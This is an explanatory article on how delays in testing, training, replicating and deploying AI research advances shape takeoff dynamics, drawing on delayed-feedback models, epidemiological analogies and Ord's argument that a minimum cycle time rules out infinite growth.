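# Feedback delay in AI research: how the time advances take to be replicated and integrated changes takeoff

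## The research loop and the delays in it

Feedback delay in AI research is the time between an improvement in an AI system's capability and the resulting rise in the productivity of AI research. AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and read papers, so a better system can help them build an even better one. But a good idea speeds up research only after researchers have tested it, built it into a new system and started working with that system. Researchers at other companies also have to find out about the idea and reproduce it before they can benefit. These delays affect whether AI progress accelerates, how fast it can accelerate, and how far the leading company pulls ahead.

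The idea of such a loop goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine able to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity would also be better than people at designing machines, and so could design even better ones. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

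The word "unquestionably" is too strong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the explosion may not follow if each further improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some necessary input runs short. Good's argument also leaves out how long each machine takes to design the next.

### One improvement, from idea to use

An advance in AI research might be a method that trains a language model to the same standard with less computing power. Such gains add up. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

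The research loop starts when a person or an AI agent has an idea and writes a first version. Small-scale tests come next, because a full training run costs too much to risk on an unproven method. These tests are informative because a model's performance tends to change predictably with the computing power used to train it. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. Experiments also use most of the research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

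If the method survives, engineers integrate it by building it into the code for the next large model and checking that it works alongside every other change planned for that model. The training run then begins with pretraining, a long phase that gives the model most of its abilities, typically by having it predict huge amounts of text. For the most powerful systems, pretraining occupies large data centres for several months. A shorter phase, fine-tuning, adjusts the model's behaviour or sharpens particular skills. Evaluators then test the result for capability and safety. The original idea starts to speed up research only when the company's researchers get to use the model after these tests.

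Suppose the tests take two months, integration one, training three and evaluation one. The idea then takes seven months to start speeding up research, and researchers use the old model until then. The wait can also be longer than the sum of the steps, because a method that misses the start of a training run by a week may have to wait for the next one.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, groups these stages into four (generate, evaluate, train, deploy) and distinguishes gains that arrive late from gains that are partly or wholly lost. Burtsev calls the fraction that gets through "operational closure". If a method works in small tests but fails in large ones, its gain is lost rather than delayed. A company with plenty of human review can have high closure if the review is efficient, while a highly autonomous company can have low closure if its agents' output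 keeps failing evaluation.

Checking a result can easily take longer than finding it, so the number of candidate results is a poor guide to how many are safe to build on. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an internal AI model, and a day later three of them had been removed because of a sign error.

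The seven months overstate the wait for part of the benefit. A more efficient training method also reduces the compute that experiments need, so researchers can run more of them well before the new model exists.

### The same improvement at a second organisation

When one organisation makes the improvement and another uses it, the feedback delay becomes a transmission delay with extra steps at the start, including the second organisation learning of the advance. Burtsev lists the channels: watching competitors, exchanging scientific information, reusing software, hiring from a common labour market, depending on shared infrastructure, and sometimes having access to the same models or tools. Some channels convey much more than others. For example, a paper with code can contain the whole method, while a rival's product launch may reveal only that something worked.

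Replication comes next, which here means reproducing the advance well enough to get its benefit. The second organisation then has to integrate the advance with its own code, data and chips, and settings that suited the first company's model may not suit its own. After that, it needs its own training run.

In the same invented example, suppose the first company keeps its method secret and outsiders learn of it only when the new model comes out in month seven. The second company spends two months on replication and one on integration, finishing in month ten. Its next training run starts in month twelve and takes three months, followed by one month of evaluation. Its researchers therefore benefit in month sixteen, nine months after their rivals. If the first company had published when its tests ended in month two, the second could have started replication five months earlier.

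If the first company sells access to its finished model, the second company can avoid most of this delay. Its researchers can use the model straight away without knowing how it was made. They get a better assistant but don't learn the method behind it, so their own next model is no cheaper to train.

### Improvements that skip steps

Many improvements don't need a training run. A better prompt (the instructions a user or programmer gives the model) can help researchers within hours. So can a change to the harness, or scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that lets a model use tools, keep notes or work alongside other copies of itself. Among software improvements, changes to pretraining take the longest to help researchers, because nobody benefits until the new model exists.

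Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the comparison to hardware, where the delays are even longer. The table follows the paper's ordering, with prompts and harnesses added at the top.

| Improvement | What has to happen before it helps research | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, tool or harness | A quick test | Hours to days |
| Fine-tuning method | Further training of an existing model | Days to months |
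| Pretraining method | A full training run | About three months for the run alone |
| Chip design | Factories adopt the design and produce a stock of chips | Many months |
| More chip production | Builders put up new factories | Years |

AI research therefore has many feedback loops running at once at different speeds, rather than a single feedback delay. Ord (2026) gives a similar list in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from chip manufacturing to harness changes, and notes that none of these loops is instant.

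How much pretraining slows progress depends a good deal on what the fast loops can do by themselves. Forethought expects developers to favour the improvements with the shortest lags and turn to slower ones as those run out. One analysis it cites found that single innovations applied after pretraining often improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, though only in particular domains. If such gains kept coming, pretraining would hold progress back much less than its length suggests. But Forethought accepts that every approach without long training runs could fail to sustain progress, and treats the question as open.

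### Takeoff, and four quantities to keep apart

Takeoff is the transition from a period in which people drive AI progress to one in which AI drives much faster progress. Forecasters disagree about whether it will happen and whether it would take months or decades. A frequently discussed version is the software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and training methods produce rapid, accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. Authors use "intelligence explosion" differently, which causes some confusion. Forethought uses it when a feedback loop makes AI progress very fast, whereas Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

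Arguments about takeoff often run together four quantities.

Loop strength is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the effects of the links in the loop. As a made-up example, if 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.8%, then 1% more efficiency raises the rate of discoveries by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4%. Whether gains amplify from cycle to cycle depends on the reproduction number, which is the ratio of loop strength to the rate at which progress gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI capability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Their back-of-the-envelope figure for the period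 since coding agents appeared is about 9%, and they think it has been rising.

Feedback delay measures when a gain arrives, not how big it is, so a loop can be strong but slow, or weak but fast. A related measure is generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. Generation time includes both the wait before the new system can contribute to research and the research it then contributes to, though mathematical models often use a single number for feedback delay and generation time.

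Doubling time, the time a measured quantity takes to double, depends on both the gain per cycle and the length of the cycle. A loop that doubles its input in one month and a loop that quadruples its input in two both have a doubling time of one month, and their growth looks identical when measured every two months. Ord uses a similar example, in seconds, to show why doubling time can't stand in for generation time. If a new technique adds 10% to the factor by which each cycle multiplies capability, then after two months the one-month loop has multiplied it by 2.2 twice, or 4.84 in total, while the two-month loop has multiplied it by 4.4 once. A falling doubling time can mean that cycles are getting shorter, or that each cycle yields more while its length stays the same. Which of these is happening determines whether singular growth, in which capability reaches infinity at a finite date, is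 possible even in theory.

Doubling times for AI efficiency depend on which kind of efficiency is measured, and they are not the length of a research cycle. Forethought reports that the computing efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, while the cost efficiency of running them has doubled about every 3.6 months since late 2021.

Capability lag is the time by which one organisation's best system trails another's on the same measure. It can be shorter or longer than the transmission delay. A company can have a short lag even if nothing reaches it from outside, because it makes the same discovery independently. Another company can copy every published method within weeks and still trail by a year because it has too few chips to use them.

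### The standard model, which has no delay

Most mathematical work on takeoff starts from an equation that economists developed to describe how research produces new ideas. In words: the speed at which AI capability grows depends on a power of its present level. In Ord's notation,

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is capability, dA/dt is its rate of growth, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the power. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant percentage rate. Below 1 the percentage rate falls as capability rises. Above 1 it keeps climbing, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Ord reads it as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality some time before that date.

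The power r depends on opposing effects. The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that research output depends on the number of researchers and on how many ideas they have already found. More researchers raise output, though they get in one another's way, and past discoveries lower it because people find the easy ideas first. If AI systems do the research, a more efficient system lets the same chips run more researchers. The number of researchers then grows with A, which can push r above 1 even while ideas get harder to find. Li and colleagues take central estimates from earlier work that imply a power of 1.39, and use them only for illustration. Caution seems right because one of those estimates implies that doubling the research workforce more than doubles its output, while Jones's crowding effect would make it less than double.

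In Forethought's toy model, a fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. It takes two papers to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each later doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half. The doublings keep getting shorter, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

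At the end of month two, the second researcher is at work as soon as the second paper is finished, although nobody has tested the result, trained anything or evaluated anything. The equation has no delay at all, so a gain made in the morning already speeds up research that afternoon. The term "doubling time" is also ambiguous in the equation. Li and colleagues start their version at a growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. Because growth is already speeding up, the first doubling takes 3.94 months, and the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If 4.5 months is instead the length of the first doubling, the equation reaches infinity after 19.00 months.

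Treating feedback as instant is a good approximation for some loops. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the howl builds in steps, one for each trip the sound makes through the air. Ord notes that when the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes the result well enough for most purposes. In AI research, a step can last months, potentially years.

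## One developer: how delay affects self-amplification

Burtsev adds a delay to the research loop. His basic model has a single developer, whose AI capability he writes as x. x rises as a fixed set of tasks gets cheaper to complete to the same standard. The scale is logarithmic, so equal increases in x mean equal percentage falls in cost.

The speed of progress is a product of three terms:

dx/dt = r × f(x) × exp(Φ)

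The first term, r, is baseline progress, the pace that people, money and chips would set without help from AI. The term f(x) is the ease of further progress, which declines as the easy discoveries run out. Burtsev measures rising difficulty by σ, the proportional rate at which f falls as x rises. The last term is AI's boost to research. It depends on capability one feedback delay ago, x(t − τ), because newer gains haven't reached the researchers yet.

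The size of the boost also depends on recursive gain and operational closure. Recursive gain, a, is how much a step in capability would raise research productivity if none of the effect were lost. Operational closure, χ, is the share of that increase that is realized. Their product is the loop strength, g = χa, and dividing g by σ gives the reproduction number, R.

One of Burtsev's scenarios starts with a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2. If capability rises by 0.01, research productivity could rise by 3%, but half of that gain is lost, leaving 1.5%. The same rise in capability makes further progress 2% harder. R is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75, which means a small gain in capability raises productivity by less than it raises difficulty.

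### The equation for a small gain

Suppose a lucky discovery puts the developer slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. Call this head start ξ, and let v be the developer's speed along the original path. (Burtsev calls v "baseline throughput", but it is the actual current speed, including any boost from AI.)

Being ahead means working on harder problems, which slows the developer by vσξ. But the head start also improves the AI systems that do research, and after the delay this speeds the developer up. The size of the speed-up depends on how big the head start was back then, so it equals vg × ξ(t − τ). Putting the two together:

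dξ/dt = −vσ × ξ(t) + vg × ξ(t − τ)

We write s for vσ, the current speed multiplied by the rate at which difficulty rises. Without feedback, a head start would shrink at the rate s, so it would last roughly 1/s on average, or about a year if s = 1 per year. During that time it generates new gains at a rate of vg, which equals s × R. Each unit of head start therefore produces R units of new head start before it fades, which is why R is called the reproduction number.

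Now suppose the head start grows at a constant exponential rate. One delay ago it was smaller by a factor of exp(−growth rate × delay). Substituting this into the equation and dividing by ξ gives

growth rate = s × (R × exp(−growth rate × delay) − 1)

The growth rate appears on both sides, so a computer has to solve the equation numerically, but its main features are visible without that.

### Why the threshold stays at 1

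At the threshold between fading and growing, the head start stays the same size, so its growth rate is zero. The exponential term is then exp(0) = 1 and the equation reduces to R = 1, whatever the delay. Intuitively, a constant head start was as big six months ago as it is today, so it makes no difference which of the two feeds research.

This holds for a much wider class of systems. Briat (2017) proves in *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays* that a constant delay never changes whether a "positive" linear system is stable. A system is positive if quantities that start at or above zero never fall below it. The same is true of delays that vary over time within bounds. If the feedback arrives over a range of delays, as it does in AI research, only its total strength affects stability. In a model like Burtsev's, the threshold therefore depends on the combined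 strength of the fast and slow loops, not on their speeds.

It matters that the delayed feedback is positive, because delay can destabilise a system when it holds back a correction. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, people keep turning the tap after they have turned it far enough, and the water swings between hot and cold. In Burtsev's model only the boost arrives late, while rising difficulty slows the developer immediately.

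### Why delay slows growth above the threshold

When R is above 1, a head start grows, so the AI systems now helping with research reflect the smaller head start the developer had earlier. The longer the delay, the smaller that earlier head start was compared with today's, and the less it adds. The head start therefore grows more slowly than it would with instant feedback, when its growth rate would be s × (R − 1).

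There is also a ceiling. For the growth rate to be positive, R × exp(−growth rate × delay) has to exceed 1. Rearranging gives

growth rate < ln(R) / delay

where ln is the natural logarithm. No value of s can get around this. A developer with far more people and chips goes through the work in each cycle faster, but still has to wait for the improved system before the next round of gains. In the limit, each cycle multiplies the head start by R and takes exactly one delay.

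Take R = 1.5. The table gives annual growth rates calculated from the equation. They aren't results from the paper.

| Feedback delay | Growth rate, s = 1 a year | Growth rate, s = 10 a year | Ceiling, ln(R)/delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 5.0 | None |
| 0.3 years | 0.35 | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| 1 year | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

A one-year delay slows a fast developer proportionally much more than a slow one. With s = 1, it lengthens the doubling time of the head start from about 17 months to a little over three years. With s = 10, the doubling time goes from seven weeks to almost two years.

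The rows also show the return on extra research effort. Increasing s tenfold makes growth ten times as fast with no delay, about three times as fast with a delay of 0.3 years, and only 1.7 times as fast with a delay of a year. At that point the developer would gain more from shortening the cycle than from doing more research within it.

Just above the threshold, Burtsev gives a useful approximation:

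growth rate ≈ s × (R − 1) / (1 + s × R × delay)

With R = 1.05, s = 1 and a six-month delay, the growth rate is about 0.033 a year, so the head start takes 21 years to double. The loop is self-amplifying, but too slowly for anyone to notice. Burtsev makes the more general point that a developer can cross the threshold without visibly accelerating, and can also progress quickly while well below it.

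Delay also makes gains fade more slowly. With R = 0.5 and s = 1, a head start shrinks at a rate of 0.50 a year under instant feedback but only about 0.31 with a one-year delay, because the developer is still benefiting from the larger head start it had a year earlier. Whether a head start is growing or shrinking, a longer delay brings the rate closer to zero.

### The same relation in epidemics

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. Their reproduction number is the average number of people that one infected person infects, and the generation interval is the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) point out in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* that a reproduction number contains no information about time. A value of 2 means that cases roughly double each generation, which could take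 days or years. The number does show whether cases are growing (above 1) or declining (below 1).

To convert between an epidemic's growth rate and its reproductive number R, epidemiologists need to know how generation intervals are distributed. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006) derived the general formula in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*. If every interval has the same length T, then R = exp(growth rate × T). If the intervals are exponentially distributed with mean T, so that many are short and a few are very long, then R = 1 + growth rate × T.

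The difference affects real estimates, such as the reproduction number of the 1918 influenza pandemic. Cases in American cities initially grew at a median rate of 0.20 a day, and Wallinga and Lipsitch took a mean generation interval of 2.85 days from a Japanese study of households. With these figures, the reproduction number is 1.77 if all intervals are equal and 1.57 if they are exponentially distributed. Using the intervals observed in the household study, they got 1.73.

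Burtsev's equation combines the two cases. It can be rearranged as

R = (1 + growth rate / s) × exp(growth rate × delay)

which is also the formula for a disease where patients first spend a fixed period unable to infect anyone, and then stay infectious for a random period averaging 1/s. The feedback delay corresponds to the fixed period. Generation time in Burtsev's model is therefore the delay plus 1/s on average. With s = 1 and a delay of 0.3 years, a generation lasts 1.3 years, most of which isn't delay at all. With s = 10 it lasts 0.4 years, and three quarters of that is delay. This is why the delay hurts so much more in the second case.

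Wallinga and Lipsitch also proved that, for a given reproduction number and average interval, growth is slowest when all the intervals are equal. Variation speeds growth because the early infections start compounding sooner, which more than makes up for the late ones. The same should apply to AI research. If R = 1.5 and every gain takes exactly six months to reproduce, the growth rate is 0.81 a year. If half of the new gains arrive after one month and the other half after eleven, the average is still six months, but the growth rate is 0.97. So ln(R)/delay is a firm ceiling only if every gain takes at least that long to reproduce. Using the average delay of a mixture of fast and slow loops would put the ceiling too low.

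The relation also shows why observed growth is a poor guide to R. If a head start grows at 0.5 a year, R is 1.04 when generations last exactly one month and 1.65 when they last exactly a year. Parag and colleagues tested the effect of a similar error on a simulated Ebola epidemic by giving their estimation method a mean generation time that was 33% too short. Their estimates of the reproduction number shifted, but the growth rates calculated from those estimates stayed mostly stable.

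The growth rate in the formula is harder to measure for AI research than for an epidemic. Health agencies can count new cases every day and calculate the rate from those counts. In Burtsev's model, the rate is that of a head start, the gap between what happened and what would have happened without some small improvement. Nobody observes what would have happened, so the rate can't be calculated from a curve of rising AI capability alone.

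### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev solves the full equation with illustrative numbers to show how a whole trajectory might look. He sets present capability at 0 and the limit of the current research approach at 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of task, is at 0.5. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning substantially better performance on the same tests, is at 0.8. Difficulty rises without limit as capability approaches 1. Operational closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as the systems improve, while the feedback delay stays at half a year.

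Burtsev chose the baseline so that, without feedback, the developer reaches the AGI threshold in 2050, which is broadly in line with two expert surveys. Only the recursive gain differs between scenarios. The peak values of R below are calculated from his formula, and the times are the ones he reports.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | Peak R | Years to AGI threshold | Years to ASI threshold | Years between them |
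|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback can matter a lot without becoming self-amplifying. In the smooth scaling scenario, R never gets near 1, yet ASI arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. AGI arrives less than three years earlier, because the benefits of feedback have had less time to accumulate by then.

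In the weak scenario, R is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well short of AGI. The developer keeps the progress it made during that period, and AGI arrives in little more than half the baseline time. In the transient takeoff, R falls below 1 between the AGI and ASI thresholds. In the rapid transition, R is still about 1.5 when capability reaches the ASI threshold.

### Crossing both thresholds within one delay

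The developer goes from AGI to ASI in 0.45 years, although an improvement takes half a year to speed up research. At first, it looks impossible for AGI to help build ASI that quickly.

In this scenario, AGI-level systems don't help the developer reach ASI at all. Capability passes the AGI threshold at year 4.50 and the ASI threshold at year 4.95. Because of the half-year delay, the systems speeding up research between those dates have the capability reached between years 4.00 and 4.45, before AGI. Systems at the AGI threshold only start to contribute at year 5.00, about two and a half weeks after the developer reaches ASI.

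The earlier systems are enough because Burtsev gives them a very large effect on research speed. Solving his equation numerically puts capability at about 0.32 in year 4.00 and 0.48 in year 4.45. With a recursive gain of 15, those levels multiply the speed of research by roughly 50 and 450. The average multiplier over the passage must be 160, since the developer covers in 0.45 years what would take 72 years without feedback. The systems behind these speedups already existed when capability crossed the AGI threshold.

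So the time between two milestones can be shorter than the feedback delay, and a short gap between them doesn't show that the feedback cycle is short. A short gap is also consistent with the ceiling on growth, which limits how fast a small head start can multiply but not how quickly capability can move from one milestone to another.

The delay still makes a huge difference in this scenario. With instant feedback, the same equation gives a passage from AGI to ASI of about five days instead of five and a half months. The AGI threshold comes after 2.9 years instead of 4.5, so a half-year delay postpones it by more than a year and a half, because every round of improvement has to wait. In the weak scenario, by contrast, removing the delay shortens the passage only from 11.8 years to 11.4. (These comparisons are calculations from Burtsev's equation and don't appear in his paper.)

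This happens because s changes during the transition. In the rapid transition, it starts at about 0.08 a year, when a half-year delay has little effect. It reaches about 2 at the AGI threshold and between 7 and 8 at the ASI threshold, because progress is much faster by then and difficulty is rising more steeply.

The result depends on how Burtsev represents the pipeline. In his equation, capability improves continuously, and any number of improvements can be in progress at once, each taking half a year to start helping research. A developer that puts most of its improvements into one large training run gets those improvements together, and may have to finish that run before starting the next. That might make it much harder to cross two thresholds within a single delay.

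### What the model leaves open

At the developer's present position, a small head start grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1, assuming that conditions change slowly compared with the head start. This threshold can't be used to predict how long R will stay above 1 or how far capability will rise in that time. In the rapid transition, conditions change so much within half a year that the simple growth-rate equation is no longer reliable, so we use the full equation for that scenario.

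All four scenarios eventually slow down because Burtsev assumes a capability limit of 1, and R has to fall towards zero as capability approaches it. The slowdown is therefore not evidence that a real takeoff would slow down. He notes that a new architecture or scientific insight could raise the limit and start another period of amplification. The single-developer version also leaves out gains from other organisations, which he adds in an extension.

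The bigger problem is that nobody has measured the quantities that determine R. Burtsev says no direct empirical estimates currently pin down the recursive gain, how closure rises with capability or how fast difficulty increases. He chose values that would produce different kinds of trajectory, and the half-year delay is just a plausible figure. Other models of the loop have the same problem. Two of the economists behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper work at METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. In a note on the paper, they call its calibration "very loose" and consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link (METR, 2026).

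In Burtsev's model, the time between AGI and ASI is more than half a century with a recursive gain of 0.5 and less than six months with a gain of 15. No measurement yet shows which is closer to the truth.

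## Why a minimum cycle time rules out infinite growth

Capability can't become infinite in Burtsev's scenarios because he puts a ceiling on it. Ord leaves out the ceiling and argues that the time each research cycle takes can also stop capability from reaching infinity at a finite date. Unless that time shrinks quickly towards zero, capability stays finite at every date, however much each cycle adds.

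### How continuous growth gets to infinity

Suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, dA/dt = A², with time in months. Doubling from level A then takes 1/(2A) months. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a month, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth. These times add up to one month, so capability passes every finite level before the month is over.

Ord applies the same reasoning to any growth law dA/dt = f(A) in which capability always keeps rising. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

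t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the total is finite, growth is singular. If it is infinite, capability keeps rising but never gets there.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) examined when growth is exponential and when it reaches infinity in finite time. In his first model, each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec thought the multiplying assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He found that growth is only exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but still reaches infinity in finite time if computing power rises with the square of knowledge.

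Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows that when the growth rate is a power of capability, the singularity comes later as the power falls towards 1. In his units, capability becomes infinite at time 1 with a power of 2, and at time 100 with a power of 1.01. But if the growth rate is A × (1 + log A), where A is capability, growth is only slightly faster than proportional and capability never becomes infinite in finite time. Growth is then doubly exponential, which means the logarithm of capability grows exponentially and the number of digits in A doubles at regular intervals.

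In the standard model, all super-exponential growth is also singular, meaning it reaches infinity in finite time. Ord suggests one way growth could be super-exponential without being singular. If there are A researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, growth is proportional to A × log A. He concedes that this requires narrow conditions in continuous models, since a little crowding or a slight rise in difficulty would prevent it. With discrete cycles, super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case.

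### The same growth in fixed steps

If each cycle instead takes a month and adds the square of the level at the start of that month, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. At the end of the first month, when the continuous model reaches infinity, the stepped version has reached 2. After ten months it has 209 digits. This growth is doubly exponential, because the number of digits roughly doubles every month.

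If each cycle takes at least a month, at most 60 can finish within five years. Each starts from a finite level of capability and adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after five years. The same is true for any other date, however large the gain per cycle. Ord notes that if each cycle added e^A to a capability level of A, capability would grow as a tower of exponentials with another level for every cycle, and it would still be finite on every date.

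The cycles don't have to be equally long either. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit before any given date.

### Ord's theorem

Ord then lets the cycles get shorter without limit. He writes Tₙ for the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ for the gain it produces, and proves that growth is singular exactly when

- the cycle lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite total, and
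- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite number.

He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. If the Zeno condition fails, the cycle lengths have no finite total, so only finitely many cycles fit before any date and the counting argument applies. If the boundlessness condition fails, the gains have a finite total, so capability has a ceiling. If both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level before then.

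Even if cycles shrink towards zero, an infinite number of them can still take infinite time. Suppose the first takes 12 months and the nth takes 12/n, so the next three take 6, 4 and 3 months. The third and fourth together take 7 months, the next four take 7.6, and the eight after that take 8.0. Each batch has twice as many cycles as the one before and always takes more than six months. Since there is no end to the batches, the total time is infinite.

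If each cycle takes half as long as the one before, starting at 12 months, infinitely many cycles fit into 24 months. The cycles take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and after each one, the time left until month 24 equals the length of the cycle that just finished. Capability would therefore reach infinity at month 24 even if each cycle added only 1 to it.

Ord explains the result with the slope of a graph. To reach infinity at a finite date, the curve has to become infinitely steep. Slope is rise divided by run, and if the run is fixed, no finite rise can make the slope infinite. So even a doubling time that falls to zero doesn't produce a singularity if cycles stay the same length.

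Large gains per cycle can't make growth singular, meaning infinite in finite time, if the cycles shrink too slowly. Ord compares a non-singular loop with a singular one. In the non-singular loop, cycle length falls as 1/n and each cycle multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. In the singular loop, cycle length falls as 1/n^1.01 and each cycle adds only 1/n to A. Whether a loop is singular is a poor guide to its growth in the near future. If both loops start at A = 1 with a first cycle of 12 months, then after 25 months A has 620 digits in the non-singular loop and is about 3 in the singular one. The singular loop takes about a century to reach infinity.

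Even if progress comes in steps, capability can become infinite in finite time (a singularity) if the waits between steps shrink fast enough. Li and colleagues model improvements that arrive at random, and more frequently as capability rises. In their illustrative example, where each improvement doubles capability, the singularity arrives after 19 months on average, with a 90% range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. They also prove that a fixed delay before improvements help research removes this singularity.

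### A continuous equation with a fixed delay

Ord gets the same result without steps if growth depends on capability one delay ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

Under the squared growth law with a one-month delay, the speed of progress during the first month depends only on capability before the start. If that capability was always 1, the speed stays at 1 and capability rises to 2. During the second month, the speed depends on capability in the first, which is never more than 2, so the speed can't exceed 4, and capability ends the month at about 4.3. The same reasoning applies to every later month, because the speed always depends on values that are already known and finite, so capability can only rise by a finite amount each month.

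Li and colleagues prove this for a fuller research equation, in which better AI systems take a fixed time to join the research workforce, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current capability. No choice of returns gives a singularity. If returns are strong enough that instant feedback would produce a singularity, growth with the delay eventually becomes doubly exponential. With a three-month delay and their central estimates, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a hundredfold gain over the starting level becomes a ten-thousandfold gain in 6.4 months and a hundred-millionfold gain in another 6.4.

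Growth starts much more slowly with the delay. In a numerical solution of the delayed equation, capability is only about ten times its starting level after 16.65 months, when the version with instant feedback reaches infinity.

### Solomonoff's example with a one-month floor

Ord illustrates shrinking cycles with an example he credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the example, AIs that run on computers do the research that makes computers faster. When speed doubles, the AIs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next ones take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and speed reaches infinity at 48 months.

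The series is Ord's simplification. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used continuous equations in which money buys computing power, computing power enlarges the research community, and a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. He assumed that a community of the original size halves that price every four years. His equations reach infinity in 4.62 years if each year's budget could buy, at starting prices, as much research capacity as the entire human computer science community. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.51. Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He instead forecast that the research community's capacity would probably grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

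Suppose that no doubling in Ord's series can take less than a month, because somebody has to make the new chips, install them and move the AI researchers onto them. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and finish at month 46.5. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, and so does every doubling after it. The tenth arrives at month 51.5. Without the one-month minimum, it would have arrived about a day and a half before month 48.

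At month 48, speed is therefore 64 times its starting level instead of infinite. After that it grows exponentially, doubling every month. The result depends heavily on the minimum cycle time.

| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings finished by month 48 | Growth per year after that |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4 | 4-fold |
| One month | 6 | 4,096-fold |
| One week | 8 | About 4.5 quadrillion-fold |
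| None | Infinitely many | Not defined |

All three minimum cycle times rule out infinite growth. A six-month minimum would also give a government or a competitor time to respond between doublings, while under a one-week minimum, growth would soon reach such absurd levels that some other limit would have to constrain it.

The example also depends on research speed being the main limit on chip development. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky guesses that if Intel's engineers had much faster or much slower computers, a doubling would take 17 or 19 months instead of 18, since computing power isn't what limits them. AI researchers would gain more from faster computers, which would speed up their thinking as well as their tools, but they would still have to wait for factories.

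### From a rising growth rate to a fast exponential

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is particularly likely. He expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and cycles get shorter, so the growth rate climbs and growth is super-exponential.
3. Cycles reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
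4. Capability approaches some limit and levels off.

The third phase is exponential only if each cycle multiplies capability by about the same factor. If each cycle adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If the factor keeps rising, growth stays super-exponential even though the cycles have stopped getting shorter. The theorem rules out infinite growth in all three cases, but fast exponential growth depends on the factor staying roughly constant, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't test.

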